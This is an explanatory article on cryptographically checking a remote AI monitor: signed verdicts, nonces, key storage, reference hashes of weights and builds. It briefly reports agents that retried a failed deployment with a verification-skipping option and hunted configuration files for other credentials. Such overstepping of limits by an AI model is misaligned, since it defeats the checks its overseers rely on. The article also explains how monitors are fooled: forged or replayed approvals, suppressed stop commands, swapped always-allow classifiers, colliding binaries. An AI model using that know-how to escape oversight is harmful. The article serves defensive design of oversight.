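# Using Hashes and Public-Key Cryptography to Check a Remote AI Monitor

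## Remote monitors, hashes and key pairs

AI agents are language models that use other software to run commands, edit files, send messages and call outside services. Companies that deploy agents often use a second program, called a monitor, to watch them. The monitor commonly runs on a different computer, sometimes in another firm's data centre, so the people who depend on it see only what comes back over the network. Cryptographic hashes and public-key cryptography, which already protect software updates and web connections, can give those people reason to believe that the messages they receive are genuine and come from the program they agreed to. Most of the difficulty is in tying a hash or key to the program the remote machine is actually running.

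An *oversight component* is a program that watches, judges, records or can stop an AI system, and that runs separately from it. One example is the classifier in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which judges the agent's proposed actions in place of a human who would otherwise click "approve". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that harmless operations such as file searches skip the check, and the classifier evaluates the rest before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the standard setting for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, partly because users had been approving 97% of prompts. With auto mode on, the classifier is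 often the only check on an action before it runs.

Another example is a log service, which records what an agent did so that someone can examine it later. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI uses a model to review each of its internal coding agents' sessions after it ends. The model looks at the agent's tool use and internal reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people. Such a review fails if somebody deletes the incriminating lines from the log beforehand.

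A server that can issue a stop command is also an oversight component. Anthropic documents a mild version, in which its server can switch auto mode off and a session that receives this answer keeps it off until the session ends. A full stop command would halt the agent. An attacker could forge this command to interrupt legitimate work, or suppress it to keep the agent running. A suppressed command is harder to notice because the server also sends no command when all is well.

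There are several reasons to run such programs on another machine. An agent that can run commands on a computer can often reach the other programs on it, including the one that is watching. Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, reproduces the abstract of a proposal called Guillotine, which considers an extreme case where a rogue AI might inspect the hypervisor (the software layer that separates virtual machines from one another) or the hardware underneath. But even an ordinary coding agent could stop a monitor on the same machine if it had a command line and permission to end processes. The monitor may also be too big to run locally. Auto mode's classifier, for example, is a large language model that wouldn't fit on most laptops. Finally, an auditor or regulator may want a log that the audited company can't edit.

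A remote monitor's verdicts must cross a network. In Claude Code sessions where Anthropic's server reviews the actions, a proxy in between can drop the results, in which case Claude Code sends its own classifier requests. If the proxy cuts the response short or makes it unreadable, Claude Code denies the action. These rules deal sensibly with faulty equipment, but rejecting unreadable results doesn't stop a hostile proxy from turning a denial into a well-formed approval.

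### Who might alter or replace the monitor

The most obvious party to distrust is the operator, who runs the machine. Checking every action takes computing power, so the operator has a reason to substitute a cheaper model or a program that always answers "allow". Because a verdict is a single word, the substitute can look much the same from outside. The threat model in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) centers on a developer who keeps an agent private, claims to run a publicly known guardrail on it, and returns answers produced without the guardrail or with a modified one. The developer may be malicious or negligent, but a user can't tell which from the answer and loses the protection either way.

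Some operators have much more at stake than a computing bill. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers governments that check on each other's AI projects. In this case, the state with an incentive to cheat has money, engineers and physical possession of the hardware.

An intruder who breaks into the machine can patch the monitor so that it approves one particular action and judges everything else correctly. Spot checks would probably miss this. The intruder can also leave the program unchanged and copy its secret key. Any computer with that key can then produce messages that look like the monitor's. Scher and Thiergart describe the same weakness in AI chips that would report their own location, because anyone who extracts a chip's private key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

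The overseen AI itself could also tamper with the monitor if it has access to the machine. The default rules of auto mode block an agent from disabling logging or changing its own permission settings. Anthropic also lists rules against writing to the agent's session transcripts and sending keystrokes to the terminal window from which the user controls Claude Code. An agent can try to bypass safeguards without having a hostile goal. In a case Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a deployment command failed a safety check and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification. In another, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. If one of those credentials had given it access to the monitor's machine, putting the monitor on a separate computer would have offered little protection. The rules against tampering are part of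 the classifier's own instructions, so they protect it only while it is intact.

### The running example

Suppose an agent proposes ten actions a second, a mix of database writes, emails and shell commands. A program called the *gateway* holds the credentials for these actions and executes each one only after a classifier called the *monitor* returns an allow verdict. The monitor runs on a machine that its operator controls. The gateway's owner, called the *relying party* because it relies on the monitor's verdicts, has no physical access to that machine.

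The gateway is a reference monitor, an old idea in computer security. Every request must pass through the monitor, which allows or denies it before it takes effect. *AgentBouncer* (2026) applies this idea to system calls, the requests that a program makes to the core of the operating system. It intercepts each call before the system executes it, so a denied operation never happens. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) does the same for an agent's tool calls. If an action is allowed, it goes to the outside service, and if it is denied, the caller receives an explanation. The running example adds a network between the decision and its enforcement, and an operator whom the gateway's owner has no particular reason to trust.

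If no verdict arrives, the gateway does nothing, so an attacker who can only block messages can halt the agent, which is annoying but visible. To get an action executed, the attacker has to produce a convincing "allow".

At ten actions a second, or 864,000 a day, a gateway that handles actions one at a time has a tenth of a second for each, including the monitor's processing. Any proof attached to a verdict must therefore take little time, and slower checks must happen once and then cover many verdicts. Reusing earlier decisions also saves time. AgentBouncer stores them for the rest of the agent's run, and its language-model judge can extend an allow decision to everything beneath a higher-level resource, such as all the files in a folder. A single forged approval could then give the agent access to many files.

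### Hashes, keys, signatures, certificates and nonces

A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any length into a short output of fixed length, its digest:

$d = H(m)$

With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the digest $d$ is 256 bits long whether $m$ is one word or an entire program. Cryptographers ask three things of $H$:

- Preimage resistance: given only $d$, nobody can feasibly find an $m$ with $H(m) = d$.
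- Second-preimage resistance: given $m$, nobody can feasibly find a different $m'$ with $H(m') = H(m)$.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different files $m$ and $m'$ with $H(m) = H(m')$.

For an ideal 256-bit hash, finding a preimage or a second preimage takes about $2^{256}$ attempts. A collision takes only about $2^{128}$, because the attacker may match any file against any other and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of files. Neither is feasible, but the difference matters if the operator wrote the monitor's code. Suppose an auditor approves the code and records its digest. An operator who didn't write it needs a second preimage to substitute a cheaper program with the same digest. An operator who did write it needs only a collision, because they can prepare two programs with the same digest, submit the good one for approval and run the other.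 Researchers have produced collisions for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so neither should be used for this purpose, even though nobody has shown a practical second-preimage attack on either.

Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone can do it. If a program and its digest come from the same server, an intruder on that server can replace both, and they will still match. The relying party has to get the digest from a separate source or get a signed digest.

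Signatures start from a *key pair*, two numbers that a program generates together:

$(sk, pk) \leftarrow \mathrm{KeyGen}()$

The owner keeps the private key $sk$ and gives the public key $pk$ to anyone who wants it. Working out $sk$ from $pk$ is infeasible. *Public-key encryption* uses the pair to keep a message secret:

$c = \mathrm{Enc}(pk, m), \quad m = \mathrm{Dec}(sk, c)$

Anyone can lock a message with the public key, and only the holder of the private key can open it. A *signature* uses a key pair in the other direction:

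$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m), \quad \mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}$

Only the holder of the private key $sk$ can compute the signature $\sigma$. Anyone with the public key $pk$ can check it, and the check fails if even one bit of the message $m$ has changed. Most schemes hash the message first and sign the digest, so they need a collision-resistant hash function.

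All this assumes that the gateway's owner has the right public key. A *certificate* is a signed statement about whose key it is:

$\mathrm{cert} = (\mathit{name},\ pk,\ \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{CA}, (\mathit{name}, pk)))$

Here $sk_{CA}$ belongs to a certificate authority, an organisation whose public key the reader already has and whose checks the reader trusts. Real certificates also contain other information, such as an expiry date. An ordinary web certificate connects a key to a name like monitor.example.com but contains nothing about the code running at that address.

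A *nonce* is a number used once. The party that wants an answer picks a fresh random value $n$ and sends it along as a challenge, and the other side signs it together with the reply:

$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, (n, m))$

Without a random challenge or a similar safeguard, an attacker could record a genuine signed "allow" on Monday and send it again on Tuesday, and the signature would still be valid. With 128 random bits, the chance of the same challenge coming up twice is negligible.

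### Encryption does not authenticate the sender

Asymmetric encryption hides a message from eavesdroppers but does not prove who sent it, though people often say it does. Suppose the monitor encrypts each verdict with the gateway's public key $pk_G$, and the gateway acts on any message that decrypts to "allow". Because $pk_G$ is public, an intruder, the operator's replacement program or the agent itself can also compute $\mathrm{Enc}(pk_G, \text{allow})$, and the gateway will act on it.

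Designers of encryption standards treat encrypting a message and authenticating its sender as separate jobs. *Hybrid Public Key Encryption* (Barnes, Bhargavan, Lipp and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, specifies a method for encrypting data of any size to a recipient's public key. The basic method offers no evidence about the sender, but in an authenticated variant the sender shows possession of a secret key that both sides already share. MLS, a protocol for encrypted group messaging, authenticates the sender with a signature, as *Analysing the HPKE Standard* describes. A member who invites someone to a group encrypts to the newcomer's public key in the basic mode and then signs the ciphertext, so the newcomer can check who sent the invitation.

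The confusion probably comes from RSA, one of the oldest public-key schemes. Textbook RSA signs and decrypts with the same arithmetic, raising a number to a secret exponent, and many introductions describe a signature as "encrypting with the private key". That description is only loosely true of RSA and is wrong for other schemes. Ed25519, for example, is a common modern signature scheme that has no encryption operation.

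Encryption can also provide authentication, but as with signing, the evidence is the use of the private key. The gateway can encrypt a fresh nonce with the *monitor's* public key and wait for the decrypted nonce. Only a party that holds the monitor's private key can decrypt it, so a correct reply shows that such a party is taking part in the exchange.

### An early proposal, and four questions

Douglas Reay combined hashes and key pairs to check a remote monitor in "Trustworthy Computing", posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 10 April 2018. The idea may be older, since a companion post, *Environments for killing AIs*, refers to 2013 as the present. Reay imagines a group of AI systems that have agreed to limit how fast they improve themselves, each watched by a program called a Monitor that can read its inner workings. The companion post raises the obvious question of who guards the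 Monitor.

"Trustworthy Computing" proposes a procedure for admitting a new AI system. Somebody writes a Monitor with a fixed budget of computing power and a fixed lifetime. Everyone, including the system it will watch, can read its code. Once all are satisfied, each sends a message, signed with its own private key, agreeing that the program with a particular hash may run. A mechanical program that hands out computing resources then launches the Monitor, which generates its own key pair and reports that it is ready. Just before the Monitor's time runs out, an updated one takes over.

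Much of this is sound. The signed hash pins down which program the parties approved, and a Monitor that makes its own keys after launch has no private key that its authors could have kept a copy of. But everyone has to take it on trust that the launching program really started the code with the agreed hash. Nor does anything connect the new public key to that code, and a different program started in its place could generate a key pair and announce itself just as confidently. In the running example the operator controls the launch, so neither step can rest on trust. The gateway's owner needs answers to four questions, all of them separate from whether an unaltered monitor judges actions well:

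1. Does the message come, fresh, from the holder of the monitor's key? If not, anyone on the network can forge an "allow" or replay an old one.
2. Which code counts as the right code? The owner needs an expected digest from a source that the operator can't quietly change.
3. Did the machine load that code? The operator can publish the approved program and run another, so the evidence has to come from something the operator doesn't control, such as a processor that measures the code and signs the result.
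4. Does the key belong to that code on that machine? Otherwise the operator can run the approved monitor in one place, show everyone the evidence for it, and sign the verdicts with a key that a different program holds.

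## Authenticating the monitor's messages

Before the gateway acts on an "allow", it has to know that the message came from the holder of the monitor's key and that it answers the action now waiting. The procedure has five steps:

1. The monitor generates a key pair on the machine or device where the private key will stay.
2. The gateway's owner enrols the public key, using a route that an attacker on the network can't alter.
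3. When the two programs connect, the gateway sends the monitor a fresh nonce.
4. The monitor signs the nonce, and the gateway checks the signature with the enrolled key.
5. From then on, the gateway acts only on verdicts that carry their own signature.

Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*, describe how to generate an Ed25519 key pair. The private key is 32 random bytes. A program hashes them and uses the result in an elliptic-curve calculation to produce a 32-byte public key. Only the public key has to leave the machine. If an engineer generates the pair on a laptop and copies the private key to the machine, anyone who can read the key from the laptop or its backups can also sign verdicts.

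The gateway's later signature checks depend on its having enrolled the monitor's real key. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, relied on a server that gives out everyone's public keys, and pointed out that an intruder who can plant a false key for that server can impersonate it. The gateway has the same problem. If it downloads the monitor's key from an address that an attacker controls, it will check signatures against the attacker's key and accept forged messages. The owner could instead collect the key in person, compare its digest over the phone, or accept a certificate from an authority whose key the gateway already has. Such an authority typically demands proof that the applicant holds the matching private key, as Housley (2025) notes in *An Attribute for Statement of Possession of a Private Key*. Without this proof,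 somebody could register the monitor's public key under another name and claim the monitor's verdicts as their own.

### The flaw in the Needham–Schroeder protocol

The challenge in the third and fourth steps is easy to get wrong. The standard example is a protocol from Needham and Schroeder's 1978 report, which lets two parties confirm each other's identity using public-key encryption. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, assumed that both parties already have each other's public keys, which leaves three messages. Here $\{m\}_{K_B}$ means the message $m$ encrypted with B's public key, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ are nonces that A and B choose:

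- $A \rightarrow B: \{N_A, A\}_{K_B}$
- $B \rightarrow A: \{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$
- $A \rightarrow B: \{N_B\}_{K_B}$

Only B can decrypt the first message, so when $N_A$ comes back, A concludes that B is there. B likewise concludes that A is at the other end when $N_B$ comes back, because only A can decrypt the reply.

Lowe showed that B's conclusion doesn't follow. His intruder, I, is an ordinary user of the network with a key of their own, and the attack starts when A opens an honest session with I:

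1. $A \rightarrow I: \{N_A, A\}_{K_I}$. A wants to talk to I.
2. $I \rightarrow B: \{N_A, A\}_{K_B}$. I decrypts the message, encrypts it again for B and poses as A.
3. $B \rightarrow I: \{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$. B replies to "A". I intercepts the reply but can't read it.
4. $I \rightarrow A: \{N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$. I forwards it unopened. It has exactly the form that A expects from I.
5. $A \rightarrow I: \{N_B\}_{K_I}$. A decrypts the nonce and returns it to I.
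6. $I \rightarrow B: \{N_B\}_{K_B}$. B now takes I for A.

The intruder, I, did not break any encryption or steal any keys. B encrypted its message with A's public key, and A decrypted it, but as part of a conversation with the intruder. Earlier authors had suggested using the two nonces as shared secrets to authenticate later messages. Lowe pointed out that if B is a bank, the intruder can include both nonces in an order to transfer £1,000 out of A's account. In the running example, A would be the monitor, B the gateway, and the intruder another customer of the same monitoring service, who could then send the gateway any verdict they liked.

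Lowe's correction adds one name to the second message, $\{B, N_A, N_B\}_{K_A}$. When I forwards this, A sees B's name where I's should be and stops. Needham and Schroeder had warned that such protocols are prone to "extremely subtle errors that are unlikely to be detected in normal operation", and Lowe published this one 17 years later. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) uses an automated checker to find the attack and to show that the corrected version is secure for a small system. It then proves that the result holds for systems of any size. *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2008) gives a proof based on real cryptography rather than an idealised model of encryption.

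The monitor's answer to a challenge should therefore name the gateway $G$ that asked:

$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_M, (\text{label}, G, n))$

If a dishonest gateway forwards $G$'s nonce as its own challenge, the monitor signs the dishonest gateway's name, so $G$ rejects the answer. (Relaying is also a danger with hardware attestation, where an operator may pass on another machine's report.) The label is a fixed piece of text that marks the signature as an answer to a challenge. If a monitor signs any bytes that arrive as a "nonce", an attacker can send it the bytes of an "allow" verdict and get them back signed.

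### What a signed verdict contains

A successful challenge doesn't protect the messages that follow it, so the monitor also signs each verdict. For a proposed action $a$, it sends

$v = (\text{label}, H(a), \text{verdict}, n, t, \mathit{id}), \quad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_M, v)$

where $n$ is a nonce that the gateway sent along with the action, $t$ is the time at which the verdict expires and $\mathit{id}$ identifies the monitor's key. Each field blocks a particular attack or mistake:

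| Field | Bytes | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 16 | An attacker gets the monitor to sign a verdict disguised as another kind of message |
| Digest of the action | 32 | An attacker moves an "allow" for a file search to a database deletion |
| Verdict | 1 | An attacker changes "block" to "allow" and the signature still checks |
| Nonce | 16 | An attacker replays yesterday's "allow" to repeat a payment |
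| Expiry time | 8 | An attacker holds back an "allow" until circumstances have changed |
| Key identifier | 8 | The gateway accepts a verdict from a different, more lenient monitor |
| Signature | 64 | Anyone can write a verdict |

Suppose the agent proposes a database write, and the gateway encodes its own name, the tool, the target and the arguments in 300 bytes. The gateway picks a 16-byte nonce and sends it to the monitor with those 300 bytes. SHA-256 reduces the 300 bytes to a 32-byte hash. With the other fields, the verdict comes to 81 bytes, and Ed25519 adds a 64-byte signature, for a total of 145 bytes. At ten actions a second, the verdicts take up only about 125 megabytes a day.

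When the verdict arrives, the gateway hashes the action it is about to execute and compares the result with the signed digest. It also checks that the nonce belongs to this request, that the expiry time hasn't passed, that the identifier matches a key its owner enrolled for this job, and that the signature is valid. If every check passes and the verdict is "allow", the gateway crosses the nonce off its list and then executes the action.

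In *ZeroGate*, Wang (2026) built a similar system. An approval service signs a permit for one exact action, and a local gate checks the permit before releasing the action. The permit contains a digest that covers a file's content as well as its destination, since checking only the destination would let the agent write a different document to an approved place. The gate's side computes its own digest from the outgoing request, because if it copied the digest from the permit, the comparison would always succeed.

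Both sides must hash the same bytes. If a program writes the same action with its fields in a different order, the digest changes and the gateway rejects a valid verdict. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which human authorised an agent, avoids this by putting its data into a standard form of JSON (a common text format for structured data) before signing it.

Nonces are only useful if the gateway records which ones it has used. Wang's gate records them in a local database, so two gates with separate databases can each accept a copy of the same permit. Having the gateway choose the nonces solves this problem, because a copied verdict won't match any request from a second gateway. A counter could be used instead and needs less memory, since the gateway stores only the last number it accepted. However, that number has to survive restarts, and the gateway has to handle verdicts that arrive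 out of order.

The expiry time guards against delayed verdicts, which a nonce check misses because the nonce is still unused. Suppose the monitor allows the deletion of a backup because another copy exists. An attacker could hold back the verdict until somebody deletes the other copy, then deliver it. Wang found that an earlier version of the gate could accept a permit that had expired while the gate waited for access to its database, because it read the clock before the wait. The gateway can also limit delays by discarding each nonce after a few seconds. This uses only the gateway's own clock, so the two machines' clocks don't have to be synchronized.

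Speed is not much of an obstacle. Ed25519 takes well under a millisecond to sign or check a message on an ordinary server. In Wang's tests, with one action at a time, requesting, signing, checking and recording a permit took no more than about 25 milliseconds for 95% of actions, a quarter of the time the running example allows. With 32 workers, the figure was 334 milliseconds. However, the approval service applied fixed rules, and a language-model classifier would add its own delay, probably a much longer one.

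If someone can plan the actions in advance, one signature can cover many of them. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng et al., 2026) describes a scheme in which a staff member signs the head of a list of instructions, and each instruction contains the digest of the next. The system releases the instructions one at a time and refuses any tool call that is out of order or doesn't fit the current instruction. This suits a fixed office procedure, but a coding agent that chooses each action from the output of its last command needs a new verdict each time.

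### Connections and evidence

Most engineers would first try TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies the current version. The two sides exchange fresh random values and agree on shared secret keys. The server then sends its certificate and signs the entire exchange so far. On the web the client usually stays anonymous, but the server can also ask it for a certificate and a signature, which is called mutual TLS. Each signature covers both sides' fresh values, so an intruder can't carry it over to another connection as in Lowe's attack.

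Mutual TLS suits the running example well and also hides the agent's proposed actions from eavesdroppers. The standard lets the application decide which certificates to accept, so the gateway must accept only the monitor's own certificate, not just any valid one. A server may also send data before the client has authenticated, so if the monitor connects to the gateway as a client, the gateway should wait for the monitor's signature before sending any proposed actions. Many companies end the TLS connection at a proxy in front of the real service. The gateway then authenticates the proxy instead of the monitor and has to trust the proxy to pass the verdicts on unchanged.

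A TLS connection also leaves poor evidence. After the opening exchange, both sides protect their messages with shared keys, and Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Data Security* that any holder of a shared key could have produced a message encrypted with it. Suppose the agent deletes a customer database, and the gateway's owner says the monitor allowed it but the operator says the monitor blocked it. A recording of the TLS session can't settle the dispute, because the gateway had the keys to forge one. With signed verdicts, the owner can give an auditor the 145 bytes and the full description of the action, and the auditor can check them with the monitor's public key. Needham and Schroeder likewise observed that signatures in general depend on the sender being able to do something the recipient cannot.

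It matters who signs a record. *Notarized Agents* (2026) surveys several formats for signed records of agents' actions. In one, the Agent Passport System, the agent signs the record of its own action. An auditor who suspects the agent would learn little from such a record. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions, requires a signed record of refusals as well as approvals, including the rule that applied and the reason. It also requires that an auditor be able to check the signature offline.

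A gateway owner who ignored a "block" could still hide it by showing the auditor only the approvals. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) offers a stricter standard for agents, under which the record shows who acted, what they did and where the action came in the session, and nobody can later deny or change any of this undetected. An 8-byte counter in each signed verdict would partly meet this standard, since a missing number would reveal a missing verdict. The auditor would also have to ask the monitor for its latest number, or the owner could drop the most recent verdicts without leaving a gap.

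In practice it makes sense to use both, with the signed verdicts travelling inside a TLS connection.

### Where to keep the private key

The simplest place to keep the monitor's private key is a file on its machine, but anyone with administrator access or access to a backup can copy it. It is safer to keep the key in a hardware security module, a separate device that signs messages on request and is designed never to release the key. Cloud companies rent out a similar service. RustCrypto's *Ed25519* library lets a program switch to either option without changes to the code that handles signatures.

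Weng and colleagues observe that these signing modules control how a cryptographic operation runs but cannot check why or when it should. An intruder who takes over the monitor's machine can therefore get a module to sign "allow", but only until the owner removes the intruder.

A copied key works from anywhere until the gateway stops accepting it, but the thief still has to get messages to the gateway and learn its nonces. That usually means controlling part of the network between the two machines or getting the gateway to connect to the thief's own computer. The thief can also backdate verdicts. A key stolen in June can sign a verdict dated March, and an auditor who sees only the signature can't tell. The operator can also disown a genuine verdict by claiming that someone stole the key. Needham and Schroeder proposed keeping a record of old public keys and the dates on which they changed,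 but this helps only if someone other than the signer also recorded when each verdict arrived. A stolen signing key doesn't let the thief decrypt old recordings of TLS 1.3 connections, because each connection used temporary keys.

The gateway has no secret to protect in this process, but its list of enrolled keys needs protection against changes, because an attacker who can add a key to the list does not need to steal one.

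### When no verdict arrives

Signatures cannot guarantee that a message arrives. An attacker who controls the network can drop every verdict, and the gateway cannot distinguish this from an ordinary outage. It has to wait for a set time and then either stop or proceed without a verdict.

If the gateway proceeds, the signatures give very little protection, since an attacker who wants a forbidden action executed only has to cut the connection until the gateway times out. If it stops, as in the running example, a ten-minute outage or attack delays 6,000 actions, some of which might be needed to finish a job that is harmful to leave half done, such as moving customer records between databases. Wang's gate stops, so if the database fails while the gate is recording a permit, the gate refuses the action even though the permit may already count as used.

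For an agent that can delete data or spend money, stopping is the better default. The owner can make stopping less disruptive by letting the agent continue with a short list of read-only actions or by enrolling a second monitor on a different network, but must decide on either in advance. Exempting "harmless" actions gives an attacker a reason to disguise harmful ones, and reading data can itself be harmful if the agent can also send that data to someone else.

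A remote stop command has the opposite problem, because silence normally means that all is well, so an attacker can keep the agent running by blocking the command. To prevent this, the server sends a signed permission to continue every five seconds, each valid for ten, and the gateway halts the agent when the latest one expires. The server stops the agent by no longer sending permissions, and an attacker who blocks them also stops it. However, any network failure longer than ten seconds stops the agent too, and up to 100 more actions can go through after the server decides to halt.

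### A valid signature from the wrong program

Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder who could read, change and replay everything on the network, and a well-designed system of signed verdicts withstands that intruder. But they also assumed that each party has its own secure computer, and the gateway's owner can't assume that the operator's machine is secure.

Suppose the operator enrols the monitor's key honestly and then replaces the classifier with a few lines of code that return "allow" for every action. The new program uses the same key, whether it reads the key from a file or sends requests to a hardware security module. It answers the gateway's challenges and fills in every field of the verdict correctly. The signature shows only that something with access to the monitor's private key approved the action, so the gateway cannot use it to tell the classifier from its replacement.

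## Deciding what to hash and publishing the expected value

The gateway's owner needs to tell the approved classifier from a program that always answers "allow". The usual method is to set a *reference value*, the digest of the approved monitor, and compare it with the digest of whatever the operator is running. But a hash only detects changes in the bytes it covers, so the first step is to decide which files make up the monitor.

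Suppose the monitor gives each action a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks anything above a threshold, which it reads from a settings file. An auditor approves the monitor with the threshold at 0.5 but hashes only the program. The operator then changes the setting to 0.99. The program's digest doesn't change, but the monitor now allows a database deletion that it scores at 0.98.

Anything else that the auditor leaves out creates a similar gap:

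| Left out of the hash | What the operator could change unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Program | Add a rule that always allows one customer's actions |
| Libraries | Make a text parser drop the end of a long command before the classifier reads it |
| Operating system | Give the monitor a different file from the one it asked for |
| Settings | Raise the blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 |
| System prompt | Add a line telling the model that database deletions are routine |
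| Model weights | Substitute a smaller, cheaper model |
| External services | Send the classifier's requests to a more lenient model |

The software beneath the monitor has to be hashed too. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a proposal for AI safety audits on isolated hardware, counts the firmware, the kernel, the program that starts the other programs, the container runtime and the application as software that everyone has to trust. Some of these are often slightly modified versions of standard packages, so their digests won't match those of the standard releases.

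Many programs let a command-line option override the settings file, so the operator could leave 0.5 in the hashed settings file and start the monitor with 0.99. To prevent this, either the hash has to cover the start-up command as well, or the program has to ignore such options.

External services are harder to cover with a hash. If the monitor sends each action to a model at another company, the hash can cover the code that makes the request, the address it goes to and the other company's public key, but not the model that answers. The owner can insist that the model run inside the hashed system, or ask the other company for the same kind of evidence about its own machines.

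Some files change too often to hash. If the monitor uses a list of malicious websites that is updated every hour, hashing the list would produce a new reference value every hour. The auditor can instead hash the list maintainer's public key, along with code that rejects any list without the maintainer's valid signature. The owner then has to trust the maintainer not to sign an empty list. Private keys should also be left out of the hash, because nobody could recompute it without knowing them.

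To combine everything, the auditor can write a manifest, a file that lists each component's name and digest in a fixed order, and hash that:

$d = H(\mathit{name}_1, H(f_1), \mathit{name}_2, H(f_2), \ldots)$

If the result is wrong, comparing the two manifests shows which component changed.

### Hashing model weights

The weights are usually by far the largest component. A model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 140 GB. One core of a modern server CPU can hash about 2 GB a second using its built-in SHA-256 instructions, so hashing the weights takes about 70 seconds. That is far too slow to repeat for every verdict but acceptable once, when the monitor starts. But Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, needed up to 26 seconds to hash an 8.6 GB model on a CPU, depending on the hash function. At that speed, 140 GB would take about seven minutes.

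Additional cores don't help with an ordinary SHA-256 digest, because the function works through a file in order and each step needs the result of the previous one. A *Merkle tree* removes this restriction. The program cuts the file into blocks $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ and hashes each one separately, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats this until only one digest is left, the root:

$h_i = H(\text{leaf}, b_i), \quad h_{\text{parent}} = H(\text{node}, h_{\text{left}}, h_{\text{right}})$

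The labels "leaf" and "node" stop an attacker from passing off a pair of digests as a block of the file. Changing any block changes the root, just as it would change an ordinary digest.

With blocks of 8,192 bytes, 140 GB of weights gives about 17 million blocks and a tree 25 levels high. Many cores can hash the blocks at once. If a developer changes one block, the program only has to recompute the 25 digests above it. Someone who has the root can also check a single block without the rest of the file, using one neighbouring digest from each level (800 bytes in total). However, the root depends on the block size and on how the program arranges the blocks, so whoever publishes the root has to publish those details too.

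Sentry builds these trees on a graphics processor (GPU), where the weights have to go anyway. Gan and Ghodsi tested it on five models with 60 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Their fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the main processor. The gain was smallest with SHA-256, because the main processor has special instructions for it. Copying the whole model into one continuous stretch of memory before hashing doubled the memory required, whereas hashing the layers in place took only 54 MB extra for the largest model. Another version gives every layer its own digest, so an auditor could see which layers a developer had retrained. All five models were far smaller than 70 billion parameters, so the speeds may not carry over to a large monitor.

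For training data, Sentry adds the digests of the individual items together instead of arranging them in a tree. The order of addition doesn't matter, so the check still works after a training program shuffles the data. With small batches of images, authentication took 13% of the time needed to load and prepare the data, compared with 41% on the main processor. For a text dataset, the shares were 5% and 76%.

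Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user who runs Sentry is honest and wants to know whether someone tampered with a download. In the running example, a dishonest operator could run Sentry on the approved weights, report the correct root and load a different model.

### Collisions in MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256

Collisions threaten a reference value only if the attacker wrote both the approved monitor and its replacement. Finding collisions in the older hash functions now takes little computation.

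Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published collisions in MD5 in 2004, and an ordinary laptop can now find one in seconds. For SHA-1, *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (2024) describes an early attack that needed at most $2^{69}$ hash computations, and dates the first collision to 2017. Marc Stevens and colleagues, who found it, used roughly 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of GPU time. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin estimated that renting enough GPUs would cost about $11,000 for a simple collision and $45,000 for one in which the attacker chooses a different beginning for each file. An operator might pay that much to avoid the cost of running a large classifier.

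Even a simple collision can fool an auditor. The attack produces two short blocks of random-looking data that leave the hash function in the same state. Because the function reads a file from start to finish, the attacker can add the same data after each block and the two files will still have matching digests. A dishonest developer could build two versions of the monitor's program, each with one of the blocks near the start, followed by identical code that judges actions properly if the first block is present and returns "allow" if the second is. The developer could then submit the first version for approval and run the other. An auditor who reads the source code might wonder why the program's behaviour depends on a block of random-looking data, but one who receives only a compiled program could easily miss it.

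The auditor can spoil a prepared collision by putting a fresh random value at the front of the file before hashing it, because the attacker computed the colliding blocks for a particular beginning. It's simpler to use SHA-256. The full function has 64 steps, and by 2024 researchers had found collisions only in versions reduced to 31 steps. They had reached 39 steps in an easier version of the problem, where the attacker also chooses a starting value that the real function fixes. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) claims practical preimage attacks on 19 and 20 steps. For now, an attacker would have a better chance of finding a component that the auditor forgot to hash than of breaking SHA-256.

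### From source code to a digest

An auditor can read the monitor's source code, but the operator runs a compiled program, and nobody can tell from the program's digest which source it was compiled from. The auditor therefore has to compile the source independently, hash the result and compare that digest with the one for the operator's program. This works only if the build is *reproducible*, which *Lila* (2026) defines as producing exactly the same bits from the same source in a specified software environment, on different machines and at different times. Without a reproducible build, as *Double Blind Evals* points out, a user can see that an isolated machine is running some fixed software but not which software.

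Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons. A compiler may insert the date or the name of the folder it ran in, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. *Reproducible Builds* (2021) distinguishes between differences caused by the surrounding machine and builds that vary even when every input is the same. Developers can fix most of these problems. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) reports that, as of November 2023, 95.2% of the packages in a current version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, and 75.8% of those in Arch Linux were reproducible.

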